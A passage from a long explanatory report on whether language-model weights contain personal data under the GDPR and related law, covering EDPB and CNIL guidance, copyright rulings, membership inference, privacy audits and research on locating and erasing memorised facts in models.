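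California addressed the question by statute in 2024, when Assembly Bill 1008 amended the state's consumer privacy act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This rules out the argument that a model is exempt because it contains only numbers. The phrase about AI systems has no equivalent of the European test of likelihood, and on its face it doesn't distinguish a memorised fact from a guess. Because it refers to AI systems, lawyers can still argue over whether it covers a file of weights with no software around it. The act also excludes publicly available information, which covers much of what a model trained on web pages could reproduce.

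### Who is able to identify the person

The EDPB addressed anonymity again in July 2026, in draft guidelines for public consultation. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cover all kinds of data, including AI models, and take account of the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (2025).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by one of its decisions and passed them, without names, to a consultancy. It had not told those people about the recipient, and argued that it didn't need to because the consultancy could not identify them. The Court accepted that data may be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. It still rejected the SRB's defence, because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, and at that point the SRB knew who they were.

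The same weights may therefore legally contain personal data for one holder but not for another. A developer that has kept its training data can check whether an output matches a real record, so it does not face the difficulty of confirmation that Hamburg described. A business that uses the model through an interface may have no way to check. But if the business processes data on the developer's behalf, the EDPB would judge the data from the developer's point of view.

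Publishing the weights increases the number of people whose ability to identify someone has to be considered. The draft guidelines cite an earlier case about a press release, in which the Court took into account what investigative journalists could find out. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people concerned, the data is personal for the recipient and indirectly for the holder too.

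The EDPB is also less reassured than Hamburg by the cost and illegality of identifying people. Most known identification techniques already require limited resources, and the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce those requirements further. It presumes that people obey the law, but evidence such as weak enforcement or past violations of the same prohibition can rebut this. A contractual ban, such as one in a developer's terms of use, does not count as a legal prohibition.

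One of the draft's examples nevertheless supports Hamburg's position. In it, someone uses a dataset to estimate the salaries of a large workforce, but gets only one right with any confidence and cannot tell which. The EDPB does not count this as successful identification. An attacker who extracts one real address among hundreds of invented ones, and cannot tell which is real, would be in the same position.

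### Three criteria for anonymity

Under the draft, data is safely anonymous if it meets three criteria. No Record Isolation means no combination of details in the data is unique to one person. No Linkage means nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere. No Inference means nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data. If data fails a criterion, its holder has to examine whether someone could single out an individual, but the failure does not automatically make the data personal.

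Models do not usually contain separate records, so the No Inference criterion matters most for them. The draft expressly applies this criterion to models, because someone may prompt a model with what they already know about a person to learn something new.

An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, rely on the data under examination, and be unobtainable from general knowledge or data about the general population. The EDPB gives the example "Green is a popular colour". Somebody might infer from this that Connor likes green. That inference is personal data about Connor, but the original statement is not, because nothing in it came from him.

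Totals and averages can fail the criterion. For example, a company publishes the combined salary of its engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The same subtraction revealed Dora's salary from the fitted line. If only certain people can see the internal report, the total fails the criterion only for them.

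Just knowing that someone's data is in a dataset can reveal something about them. If a dataset covers the members of a rowing club, anyone who works out that Alex is in it learns that Alex belongs to the club. Working out that Alex's data was used to train a model on general web pages would usually reveal much less.

### Comparing results with and without one person

It is not always obvious whether an inference relies on someone's data or on general patterns. The EDPB would ideally have the holder trace how the inference arises. Where automated processing is too opaque to trace, the EDPB proposes a comparison, which footnote 43 sets out in symbols.

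Let *D* be the original data and *A* the process applied to it, so that *A*(*D*) is the result to be tested. Let *D′* be the same data with everything relating to John Smith removed, and let *S* be some property of his, such as his salary. The comparison is between

*A*(*D*) and *A*(*D′*)

If an inference about *S* works the same way from both results, it comes from data about the population. If it works only from *A*(*D*), it relies on his records, so *A*(*D*) relates to him.

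For a model, *A* is training and *A*(*D*) is the set of weights. The comparison is then essentially Feldman and Zhang's counterfactual definition of memorisation, with one person's records in place of a single training example. It shifts the legal question from whether a fact is visible in the weights to whether the person's data made a difference.

In the payroll example, someone who knows the other three records can calculate Dora's salary of 80 from the two weights of the line fitted with her data, so for that person those weights relate to Dora. The same person could not calculate her salary from the line fitted without her data.

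#### A correct guess

If Dora earns 60, the line is the same with or without her record, so no inference can depend on that record. Under the EDPB's comparison, the line contains nothing about her, although it gives her salary correctly.

The draft reaches the same result for a bank that finds a pattern in old loans and uses it to assess a new applicant. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but this does not make the old loan data relate to them. Hamburg's separation of model and output is correct for predictions of this kind, but Hamburg mistakenly applied it to memorised facts as well.

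#### An invented fact

False outputs are harder to classify. When Dora earns 80, the line's estimate of 74 is wrong, but it still depends on her record, because without that record the estimate would be 60. Similarly, a chatbot trained on Dora's staff page might give her real job and add a criminal conviction that appears nowhere in the data. If a model trained without her pages produced nothing about her, the false conviction would depend on her records even though none of them mentions it.

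In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that people may extract inaccurate personal data from a model. Its 2026 draft assesses identification techniques by their ability to produce accurate results, which could exclude false information that a model makes up about someone. More plausibly, the draft means that a technique must identify the right person, even if some of what it yields about that person is false. The right to rectification would make little sense if false information could not be personal data.

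A model can invent information about people who do not appear in its training data. Pesch notes that a prompt naming such a person can be enough to trigger such an error, and that lawyers have paid too little attention to these errors compared with extraction. For someone absent from the training data, *D* and *D′* are the same, so the comparison can never show that the weights relate to that person, and only the output relates to them.

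#### A fact on other people's pages

When many pages repeat a fact about Dora, leaving out only one of them shows little. Footnote 43 avoids this problem by removing all data relating to the person. The draft's definition of a record covers every value known to relate to someone, even if it also belongs to another person's record, so a colleague's blog post about Dora would have to be removed too.

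The comparison requires finding all those pages first. If the search misses a few copies, a model trained on the remaining data may still produce the number, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that it came from general knowledge. Removing whole pages causes the opposite problem, because a change in the model might result from the loss of other people's information.

The draft's glossary does not define "general knowledge", which leaves the treatment of public figures unclear. A prime minister's date of birth is personal data, but many people would also call it general knowledge. If the term is read broadly, a model could reproduce a famous person's details without making a "meaningful" inference. That reading might also cover any private person whose details had spread widely enough, which would reduce protection for those who need it most.

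#### A model too expensive to retrain

No developer will retrain a large language model for every person who asks. The draft has a fallback for when neither tracing nor comparison is possible, for example because the holder has deleted the original data. The holder may then show that the inference could have come from general knowledge or population data, and so presumably did not rely on the person's records.

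The EDPB does not say whether high cost is also a reason to use this fallback. If it is, the outcome depends on the kind of fact. A developer could easily show that a model might guess a teacher's approximate working hours, but could hardly show that it might guess a ten-digit phone number, so not having a second model would not help the developer with the phone number.

Retraining once would not always be conclusive either, because two models may differ by chance. The draft requires that the data lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person, but sets no numerical threshold.

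Finding that a model contains one person's data also does not settle whether it contains another's. The draft treats a whole dataset as personal if it contains even one identifiable person's data, unless someone handles that part separately, which is hardly possible with weights. A model may therefore come under the GDPR because it contains John Smith's phone number, even if it contains nothing about Dora, and her access request would still need its own answer.

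### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights contain copyrighted works. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters in Germany, brought the Munich case over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT had reproduced. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court found the lyrics were reproduced both in the model and in its answers to users. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it enough that the model could produce the lyrics in recognisable form, even though they existed only as probability values spread across many weights. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%, which makes coincidence unlikely.

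In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images, was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because its weights did not store or reproduce them. The judge accepted, however, that an infringing copy need not be a physical object.

The rulings differed partly because the facts did. GEMA had shown that simple prompts produced its lyrics, whereas Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial. The London ruling is therefore weak support for the view that weights never contain works. The court might have decided otherwise if it had seen a model return a photograph almost unchanged.

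Neither ruling comes from a country's highest court. OpenAI announced an appeal against the Munich ruling, and it was still pending in April 2026, according to Förster (2026). Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* calls it surprising that the Munich judges did not refer the case to the EU Court of Justice. Förster also records a split among German scholars. Hofmann finds the reasoning on copies in the model convincing at its core, while Peukert objects that the weights do not represent any particular work. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* similarly accuses the court of stretching the meaning of "reproduction". Peukert's objection is close to the second step of the Hamburg argument, and memorised passages count equally against both.

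The Munich court's treatment of scattered probability values would carry over easily to data protection. Its test of whether lyrics are recognisable would not, because copyright protects an author's expression, whereas the GDPR covers a fact about Dora in any wording. GEMA also claimed that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters by name, which was the claim closest to data protection. It brought that claim under German personality law, not the GDPR, and the court dismissed it.

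## Finding out what a model holds about one person

A stranger's phone number can be enough to bring a model under the GDPR, but that tells Dora nothing about her own data. If she sends the developer an access request, it has to deal with three separate questions:

- Was her data in the training set?
- Do the weights retain any of it?
- What does the model output when someone asks about her?

Searching a payroll table for an employee's name shows what the table holds about her. With a model, whether it was trained on information about her, whether it retained that information, and whether it outputs it are separate questions. The model may have been trained on her staff page but retained nothing specific from it, or it may have retained her phone number but not produce it in ordinary use. It may also state her native language correctly without having been trained on any page about her.

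### Searching the training data

A developer that has kept its training data can look for Dora's data there, although a large collection of web text may be hard to search by keyword. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) suggests that the person supply the addresses of the relevant web pages, which the developer can check against an index of the pages it scraped. A username or photograph may also help. If the developer finds her data, CNIL recommends that the developer include any labels and metadata in the copy it sends her.

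The developer may no longer have the training data to search. If it cannot identify people in that data, CNIL does not require it to keep the data just to answer later requests. Even if a search finds a person's data, it does not show what the weights retained.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. The simplest version looks at the loss, since training lowers a model's loss on the text it uses. But any good model has a low loss on a stock phrase, whether or not it trained on that particular copy. Stronger tests therefore compare the model with reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, studied one called the Likelihood Ratio Attack. To test a record *x*, the tester:

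1. trains many reference models of the same design on random samples of similar data, about half of which include *x*;
2. measures each reference model's loss on *x*;
3. fits one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with *x* and another to the losses of those trained without it;
4. measures the target model's loss on *x* and compares the height of the two curves at that point.

The score is the ratio of the two heights:

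Λ(*x*) = *p*_in(loss on *x*) / *p*_out(loss on *x*)

A score above 1 is evidence that the text was in the training data. Suppose the reference models trained with Dora's page have an average loss of 2.0 on it and those trained without it average 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.0, the score is about 1.65. Someone who had put the chance that the page was in the training data at 50% should now raise it to 62%.

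The tester picks a cut-off and classifies records that score above it as training data. The true positive rate is the share of training records that score above the cut-off, and the false positive rate is the share of other records that do. Lowering the cut-off raises both. Researchers often summarise this trade-off as the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, or AUC, which is the probability that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A test can work well for a few records and still have a low AUC, so researchers also report the true positive rate at very low false positive rates.

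Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on web text. When models went through their training data once, as is common for large models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 made almost no difference. Repeating the data raised the AUC, which reached 0.797 for one model after ten passes.

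For many individual training records, the chance of a correct verdict was close to 50%, and changing only the order of the training data could reverse the verdict. Longer records and those that came late in training were generally easier to detect, so a test might miss Dora's page because the model trained on it early.

Tests without reference models need less computation but are usually weaker, and in controlled comparisons they often barely beat chance. Some studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they compared training text with text from after the model's training cutoff, so the tests may have picked up differences between older and newer text. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to audit a finished model without retraining it or setting data aside in advance, but its membership test is for whole datasets, not for one person's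 page.

Even when the test correctly identifies a record as training data, that does not mean anyone can recover the record. Of the 1,000 records with the highest scores in one experiment, 713 had been in the training data and 287 had not. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 in practice. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A developer that used this test to answer access requests could wrongly tell some people that it had trained on their data. Even when its answer was correct, it might be unable to show the person anything the model had retained.

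### Testing facts about a named person

Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* starts with a person rather than a document. Its dataset, WikiMem, contains more than 5,000 test sentences covering 243 properties, such as occupation, spouse and blood type, taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each sentence has a slot for a name and a slot for a value, as in "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris". The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the sentence with the true value, then compares it with the probabilities for 100 false values.

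The measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is higher when the model finds a sentence less probable. For a sentence about person *h* with value *v*, made up of tokens *w*₁ to *w*_T, it is

NLL(*h*, *v*) = −Σ log P(*w*_t | the tokens before it)

Some values are probable for anyone, and some names suggest a nationality or a sex. The score tries to remove both effects:

*s*(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − α × average of [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h̃*, *v*)]

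Here *h*₀ is a generic subject, such as "this person", and *h̃* stands for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Jane Eod" for Jane Doe. Staufer set α to 1. The terms with the generic subject then cancel, leaving

*s*(*h*, *v*) = average NLL(*h̃*, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)

The score measures how much more probable the sentence is with the real name than with a scrambled one. Suppose "Dora is an accountant" has a negative log-likelihood of 14, and the same sentence averages 17 with scrambled names. "Accountant" then scores 3. If "nurse" scores 1 and every other false value scores less, the true value ranks first, and the model passes the test for that wording.

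Staufer tested 15 models, with 410 million to 70 billion weights, on 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. The test covered only five of the 243 properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. By a strict measure requiring consistency across eleven wordings, Llama 3.1 8B had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the others. Larger models did not always score higher, and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama reached only 18.7% for the lesser-known group. One Mistral model had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 people in that group.

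Llama 3.1 8B's success rate for well-known people rises above 80% if success with any one wording is enough. Staufer suggests that this lenient standard may be sufficient under the GDPR, which considers what people can find out by reasonably likely means. But it also makes lucky successes more likely. If one true value competes with 100 false ones, a random ranking has about a 10% chance of putting the true value first for at least one of eleven independent wordings. Scrambling a name may also remove clues to a person's background, so some of the apparent memorisation may be guesswork based on the name.

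### Ordinary people

Everyone in Staufer's test had a Wikidata entry, which most people don't have. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) adapted the method for ordinary people and commercial chatbots, which usually don't let a tester score an arbitrary sentence. They asked the chatbot to complete sentences that ended with the first two letters of a possible answer, mixing the true beginning with 20 random ones. In the main study, 303 EU residents tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on facts they chose about themselves and judged 45% of its top answers correct.

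| Fact | People who chose it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 8 | 88% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

The model did well on facts that are easy to guess. The number of people someone has killed is almost always zero, and a name often suggests a person's sex and language. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% among those who did not. The model did poorly on birth dates and phone numbers, so there is little sign that it had memorised records about these people, though very few of them tested a phone number.

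Staufer and Morehouse note that GPT-4o was also fairly accurate for less common traits, such as blue eyes, which a model that always guessed the most common answer would get wrong. But the test itself may have raised this accuracy. For a participant with blue eyes, the prompts included "bl", whereas the random beginnings always contained a vowel, so they could never be "bl". The scoring subtracts what the model would answer about an unnamed person, but this may remove only part of the advantage.

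In a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) conclude that such tests show what a model associates with a name but not where the association came from. A correct answer could come from a memorised record, an inference, a combination of clues or a population average. The difficulty of guessing the fact still matters, as it does in extraction tests. Staufer and colleagues put the chance of guessing a full date of birth at less than one in 35,000.

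### CNIL's procedure for requests about a model

According to CNIL, a person's presence may be obvious in a model designed to output training data about people. For other models, CNIL does not think a controller can generally find everything the model has memorised about a person unless that person supplies more information. A controller in that position may be able to demonstrate under Article 11 of the GDPR that it cannot identify people in the model. It must tell the person so, if possible, and let them supply information that would help. CNIL recommends that the controller specify what information that is.

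If the developer still has the training data, CNIL suggests searching it for the person, then testing whether the model reproduces what the search found. Otherwise, the developer can choose tests based on the kinds of data it used. For generative models, CNIL recommends a standing procedure with carefully selected prompts. The developer may also ask the requester for prompts they believe reveal their data. A public figure, for instance, could give the start of their encyclopedia entry to see whether the model completes it.

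A controller that confirms the model has memorised a person's data must tell that person. If they have asked for a copy of their data, the controller should also send them the results of its investigation, including example outputs. If tests are inconclusive, CNIL recommends telling the person that the model may have memorised their data. If the developer still has the training data and finds the person's data in it, it should confirm that it used their data for training.

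CNIL also warns against confusing a model with the system around it. If a chatbot finds Dora's job title through a web search, its answer is not evidence of what the weights hold. The developer should therefore run its tests with search and any connected databases switched off. If another company has added a database containing her details, she has to send that company the part of her request that covers the database.

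### The dispute over Article 11

If CNIL's position is read broadly, developers could use Article 11 to avoid requests, which Grasshoff and colleagues call a "dangerous loophole". Asking requesters for prompts that reveal their data is also circular, because Dora is asking in order to find out what the model can reveal. A politician can quote a public biography, but someone whose details were in a leaked customer list may not know that the list exists.

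Grasshoff and colleagues also give the opposing argument, that auditing a model may require the extra processing that Article 11 is meant to spare controllers. They see a particular conflict with Article 11 when a controller does not hold the training data and has to probe the model from outside. Any attack on a model can also expose other people's data. A prompt about Dora might return the home address of a different Dora, which the developer would otherwise never have seen.

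The risk of exposing other people's data justifies limiting tests, but it is a poor reason to refuse them altogether. A large extraction campaign on behalf of one person could expose many other people's data, whereas a few prompts based on details Dora has supplied would expose far less. The developer can leave other people's data out of its reply. A developer that wants to treat its model as anonymous will usually have to run much broader attacks anyway. The controller also has to demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, which is hard to do without testing the model. CNIL adds that its position reflects current techniques and may change as they improve.

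### Three difficult requests

Suppose the requester, Anna Schmidt, shares her name with many people. A search of the training data will find pages about several of them, and she can narrow the results by giving her employer or the address of a page. The model's answers are harder to separate because it may combine details from different people or default to a famous namesake. Adding "from Stuttgart" to the prompt helps identify her, but Staufer and colleagues warn that such context can also steer the model towards stereotypes. In the WikiMem tests, adding true facts about a person lowered the measured memorisation, so a negative result with a detailed prompt is weak evidence that the model retains nothing about them.

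In the study of EU residents, Staufer and Morehouse report that GPT-4o was no less accurate for people with common names (50.0%) than for people with rare ones (45.6%). This fits guesswork better than recall of individual records, since namesakes should make recall harder. It also means that the developer cannot rely on a correct answer to show that it has found the right person.

If a private person's phone number appeared on one page, used once in training, the developer may be unable to tell whether the model retains it. The developer can find the page if it has kept an index of its sources. But membership inference may do little better than chance, and the number may not appear in response to any prompt the developer tries. An honest reply would say that the page was in the training data, that the tests did not recover the number, and that the model may still retain it, as GPT-2 retained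 some text from a single document. If the developer has deleted the training data, it may not be able to confirm even that the page was there.

Suppose a model correctly answers that Dora's native language is German. If the model usually gives the same answer about invented people with similar names, its answer about Dora is no evidence that it retains her data. The model's confidence is not reliable evidence either. Staufer and Morehouse found that many models confidently gave "+1" as a phone number or "ambidextrous" as a person's handedness, apparently as default answers. The answer about Dora's language is still personal data when the chatbot produces it, so the developer should include it in its reply, along with the evidence that it was probably a guess.

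### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) recognises the right of access and lets users export their ChatGPT history and account data. People can send other requests through a web portal or by email. The policy refers them to a separate notice for data that OpenAI collected from the internet to train its models. The section on rights includes no offer to test a model for information about a named person. An account export will show Dora what she typed into ChatGPT, but not what its model learned from her employer's website.

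Canadian regulators examined how OpenAI handled access requests in a joint investigation of ChatGPT. Their findings, announced on 6 May 2026, included shortcomings in how OpenAI handled these requests, White reports in *Probe finds ChatGPT's model training violated Canada's federal, provincial privacy laws*. The investigation focused on ChatGPT's early models, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta. OpenAI has since improved its automatic reply to access requests, which now better explains how to obtain different types of personal information, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*.

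## Whether a fact has a location in the weights

If tests confirm that a model retains Dora's phone number, the developer still has to remove the number and leave everything else as it was. With a payroll table this is easy, because everything about her is in one row. Researchers have looked for something similar in neural networks. They call this localisation, which means identifying the weights or components responsible for a given output. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the "location" of a fact can mean any of four things:

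- the weights that hold the information
- the components that produce the answer when the model runs
- the places where a change to the weights would alter the answer
- the training documents that caused the model to give it

These differ even in the payroll line, which is 10 + 16 × years when Dora's record is included and gives 74 for her four years. The information about her salary is in the two weights together. The 16 contributes 64 of the 74, and the 10 contributes the rest. Raising either the 10 to 16 or the 16 to 17.5 would make the line give her true salary of 80. The fact that changing the 10 works, although it contributes less, does not show that her salary was there. The 74 also depends on everyone's record in the training data. It would be 60 without Dora's record and about 76.7 without that of the colleague with one year of work.

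Different rights call for locating different things. To correct or erase one person's data in the weights, a developer needs to find a place where a change works and does little other damage. Article 15 entitles people to available information about the source of their data, which here means the training documents that contained it.

### Causal tracing

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately. The units of the feed-forward network are its neurons. The lists at each stage are the model's internal states, and unlike the weights, they change with every prompt.

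Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the internal states that matter for a particular fact. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The tester:

1. runs the model normally and saves every internal state;
2. runs it again with random noise added to the numbers for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer;
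3. repeats the noisy run, but puts back the saved state at one token in one layer and lets the model continue from there;
4. measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, and does the same for every other token and layer.

The score for each state is

indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the model's representation of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward networks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6.

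Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward networks in the middle layers work like a lookup table. The subject's name is the key, the network returns what the model has learned about that subject, and attention carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. As a test, they rewrote weights in one of these layers to replace a fact, and the model gave the new answer.

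This picture is still influential. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same site in a newer kind of model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) assumes that factual knowledge is mainly in feed-forward layers, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites successful edits as strong evidence that it is.

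Causal tracing, however, shows only that information about the answer was present at some stage of the calculation, not which weights put it there. A successful edit does not identify those weights either, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could already state correctly. They then edited each fact at several layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer. If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best in the layers where it locates the fact.

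The study found almost no relationship between the tracing results for a layer and the success of edits there. In most layers the correlation was close to zero, and in layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, although the usual methods edit layers 4–9 and work well. Edits scored above 96% on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But these high scores are also evidence that an edit can succeed without changing the layer where tracing locates the fact.

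Hase and colleagues then tried four other versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped predict an edit's success mainly when the edit, like tracing itself, used a noisy version of the subject's name. Even then, picking an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

Researchers commonly check a proposed location by making a change there and seeing whether the model behaves as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025) question this practice in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* The payroll line shows why the check is weak, since changing either weight gives the right salary.

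Causal tracing would be of little use for a request from Dora. It needs a prompt that the model already answers correctly, so the developer must find the fact before tracing can start. Tracing then identifies a token and a range of layers, but those layers also serve a great many other facts. However, edits have been found to work without tracing, so a developer cannot refuse to correct a fact merely because it does not know which weights hold it.

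### Looking for memorised text

Thousands of documents say that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but a private person's address may appear in only two or three. A model might store such rare details differently, so some researchers have tried to locate memorised examples in the weights.

The most encouraging result for erasure comes from image classifiers. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. They then switched off the most important neurons for an image, one at a time, until the network's answer changed. For a network trained on small photographs, this took about 5 neurons for a mislabelled image and about 16 for an ordinary one. The neurons were scattered over many layers.

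Maini and colleagues also reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave the wrong labels afterwards, so the information must also have been in other layers. However, a label is a single choice among ten, whereas a sentence about Dora contains many tokens, each of which may depend on different neurons.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested five localisation methods on language models in two ways. First, they trained a small, randomly chosen set of weights to memorise a new sentence and checked whether each method could find those weights. They therefore knew the right answer, which is not known for text memorised during ordinary training. Second, they used each method to pick neurons for a passage memorised during ordinary training, switched those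 neurons off, and checked whether the model lost that passage but kept others.

Both tests ranked the methods in the same order. With the best one, switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B made the model forget 57.7% of the passage's tokens on average. But with every method, it was hard to erase one passage without damaging other memorised passages. A developer acting on Dora's request could therefore remove only part of her data, and remove some of somebody else's with it.

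Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) offer an explanation in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They continued training two copies of a Pythia model on nearly identical data, with some new passages included for only one copy. This is a small-scale version of the EDPB's comparison with and without one person's data. They then moved internal states from the copy that had memorised a passage into the copy that had never seen it.

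The second copy could then produce the next one or two tokens of the passage, but almost never four. It could predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens without help. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers worked even when the second copy used its own weights to process the transferred state. Huang and colleagues concluded that a model memorises only part of a passage and reconstructs the rest from its general knowledge of language. A few low layers differed more between the two copies and probably held memorised information, but the researchers could not fully isolate it.

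This makes sense for personal data, because only a few tokens in a memorised sentence giving Dora's address, such as the house number, are specific to her. A search for the weights behind the whole sentence will mostly find components that the model needs for other text. Removing neurons may also leave the information available through other prompts. After Huang and colleagues removed neurons from a small model, the longest stretch of output matching the memorised text averaged 4 tokens with the original prompt, but 14 when they tried prompts that started or ended at different points in the text.

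Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) reports that this depends on the task, based on an experiment in which models memorised wrong labels for 12 language tasks. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), which examined a model with 125 million weights, points to an attention head (one of the separate units that make up attention) in a low layer.

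In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues reported what looks like a much more precise location. They scored each weight in Pythia 1B by its contribution to learning 64 memorised passages. Setting the top 0.002% (at most about 20,000 weights) to zero stopped the model from reciting the passages and changed the average loss on other text by less than 0.1. They excluded the weights that turn tokens into numbers, because changing those damaged the model as a whole.

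The researchers chose these weights for all 64 passages together, so the result does not show that each passage has its own location. In the same model, switching off a single attention head in the first layer left only six of the passages extractable, though it did more damage to other text. A component that dozens of unrelated passages need is probably part of the mechanism for reciting them, so switching it off could prevent recitation without erasing the passages. Switching off one head did not have the same effect in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

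*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what a single request needs, because its search starts from one passage. The search takes the first informative token of the memorised continuation, scores how strongly each feed-forward layer contributes to that token, and keeps at most five layers before choosing neurons within them. A developer could run this search for Dora's address if it already knew the memorised text and a prompt that produced it. However, the search would identify the neurons that produce one token from one prompt, and the model might also produce her address in other ways.

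### Separating memorisation from general ability

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the part of the weights responsible for most of the memorisation, rather than for where one passage is stored. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction, meaning a combination of changes to many weights at once.

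The loss on a memorised passage rises sharply when the weights move in a few particular directions, because a small change is enough to spoil an exact recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so the average loss over a large amount of text is almost flat along them. Directions that support general abilities affect most text, so the average loss stays curved along them. The directions that are flat on average should therefore contain much of the memorised material.

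Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, from about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix, they approximated the curvature in a direction as a product:

curvature ≈ λ × μ

Here μ measures how strongly typical inputs to the matrix point in that direction, and λ measures how much the loss responds on the output side. In three of the model's 32 layers, they ranked the directions by the product of μ and λ, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

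Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used in choosing the settings, it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which learns from examples of the text to remove, left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
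| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model followed the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives and hardly changed for facts such as a country's largest city.

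Details about private people are usually rare too, so an edit of this kind might remove many of them. But the developer could not aim it at Dora, and would have to test afterwards whether her number was gone. The edit would also remove correct facts that nobody had asked the developer to delete. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to delete memorised text completely, and expect some of it to return if someone trains the model further.

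Curvature is also a limited guide to individual records in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how sharply the loss changes with the image instead of the weights. The measure helped to show when a model as a whole had begun to memorise, but did not show how many copies of a particular image were in the training data. For individual images, the paper uses a counterfactual test.

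### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

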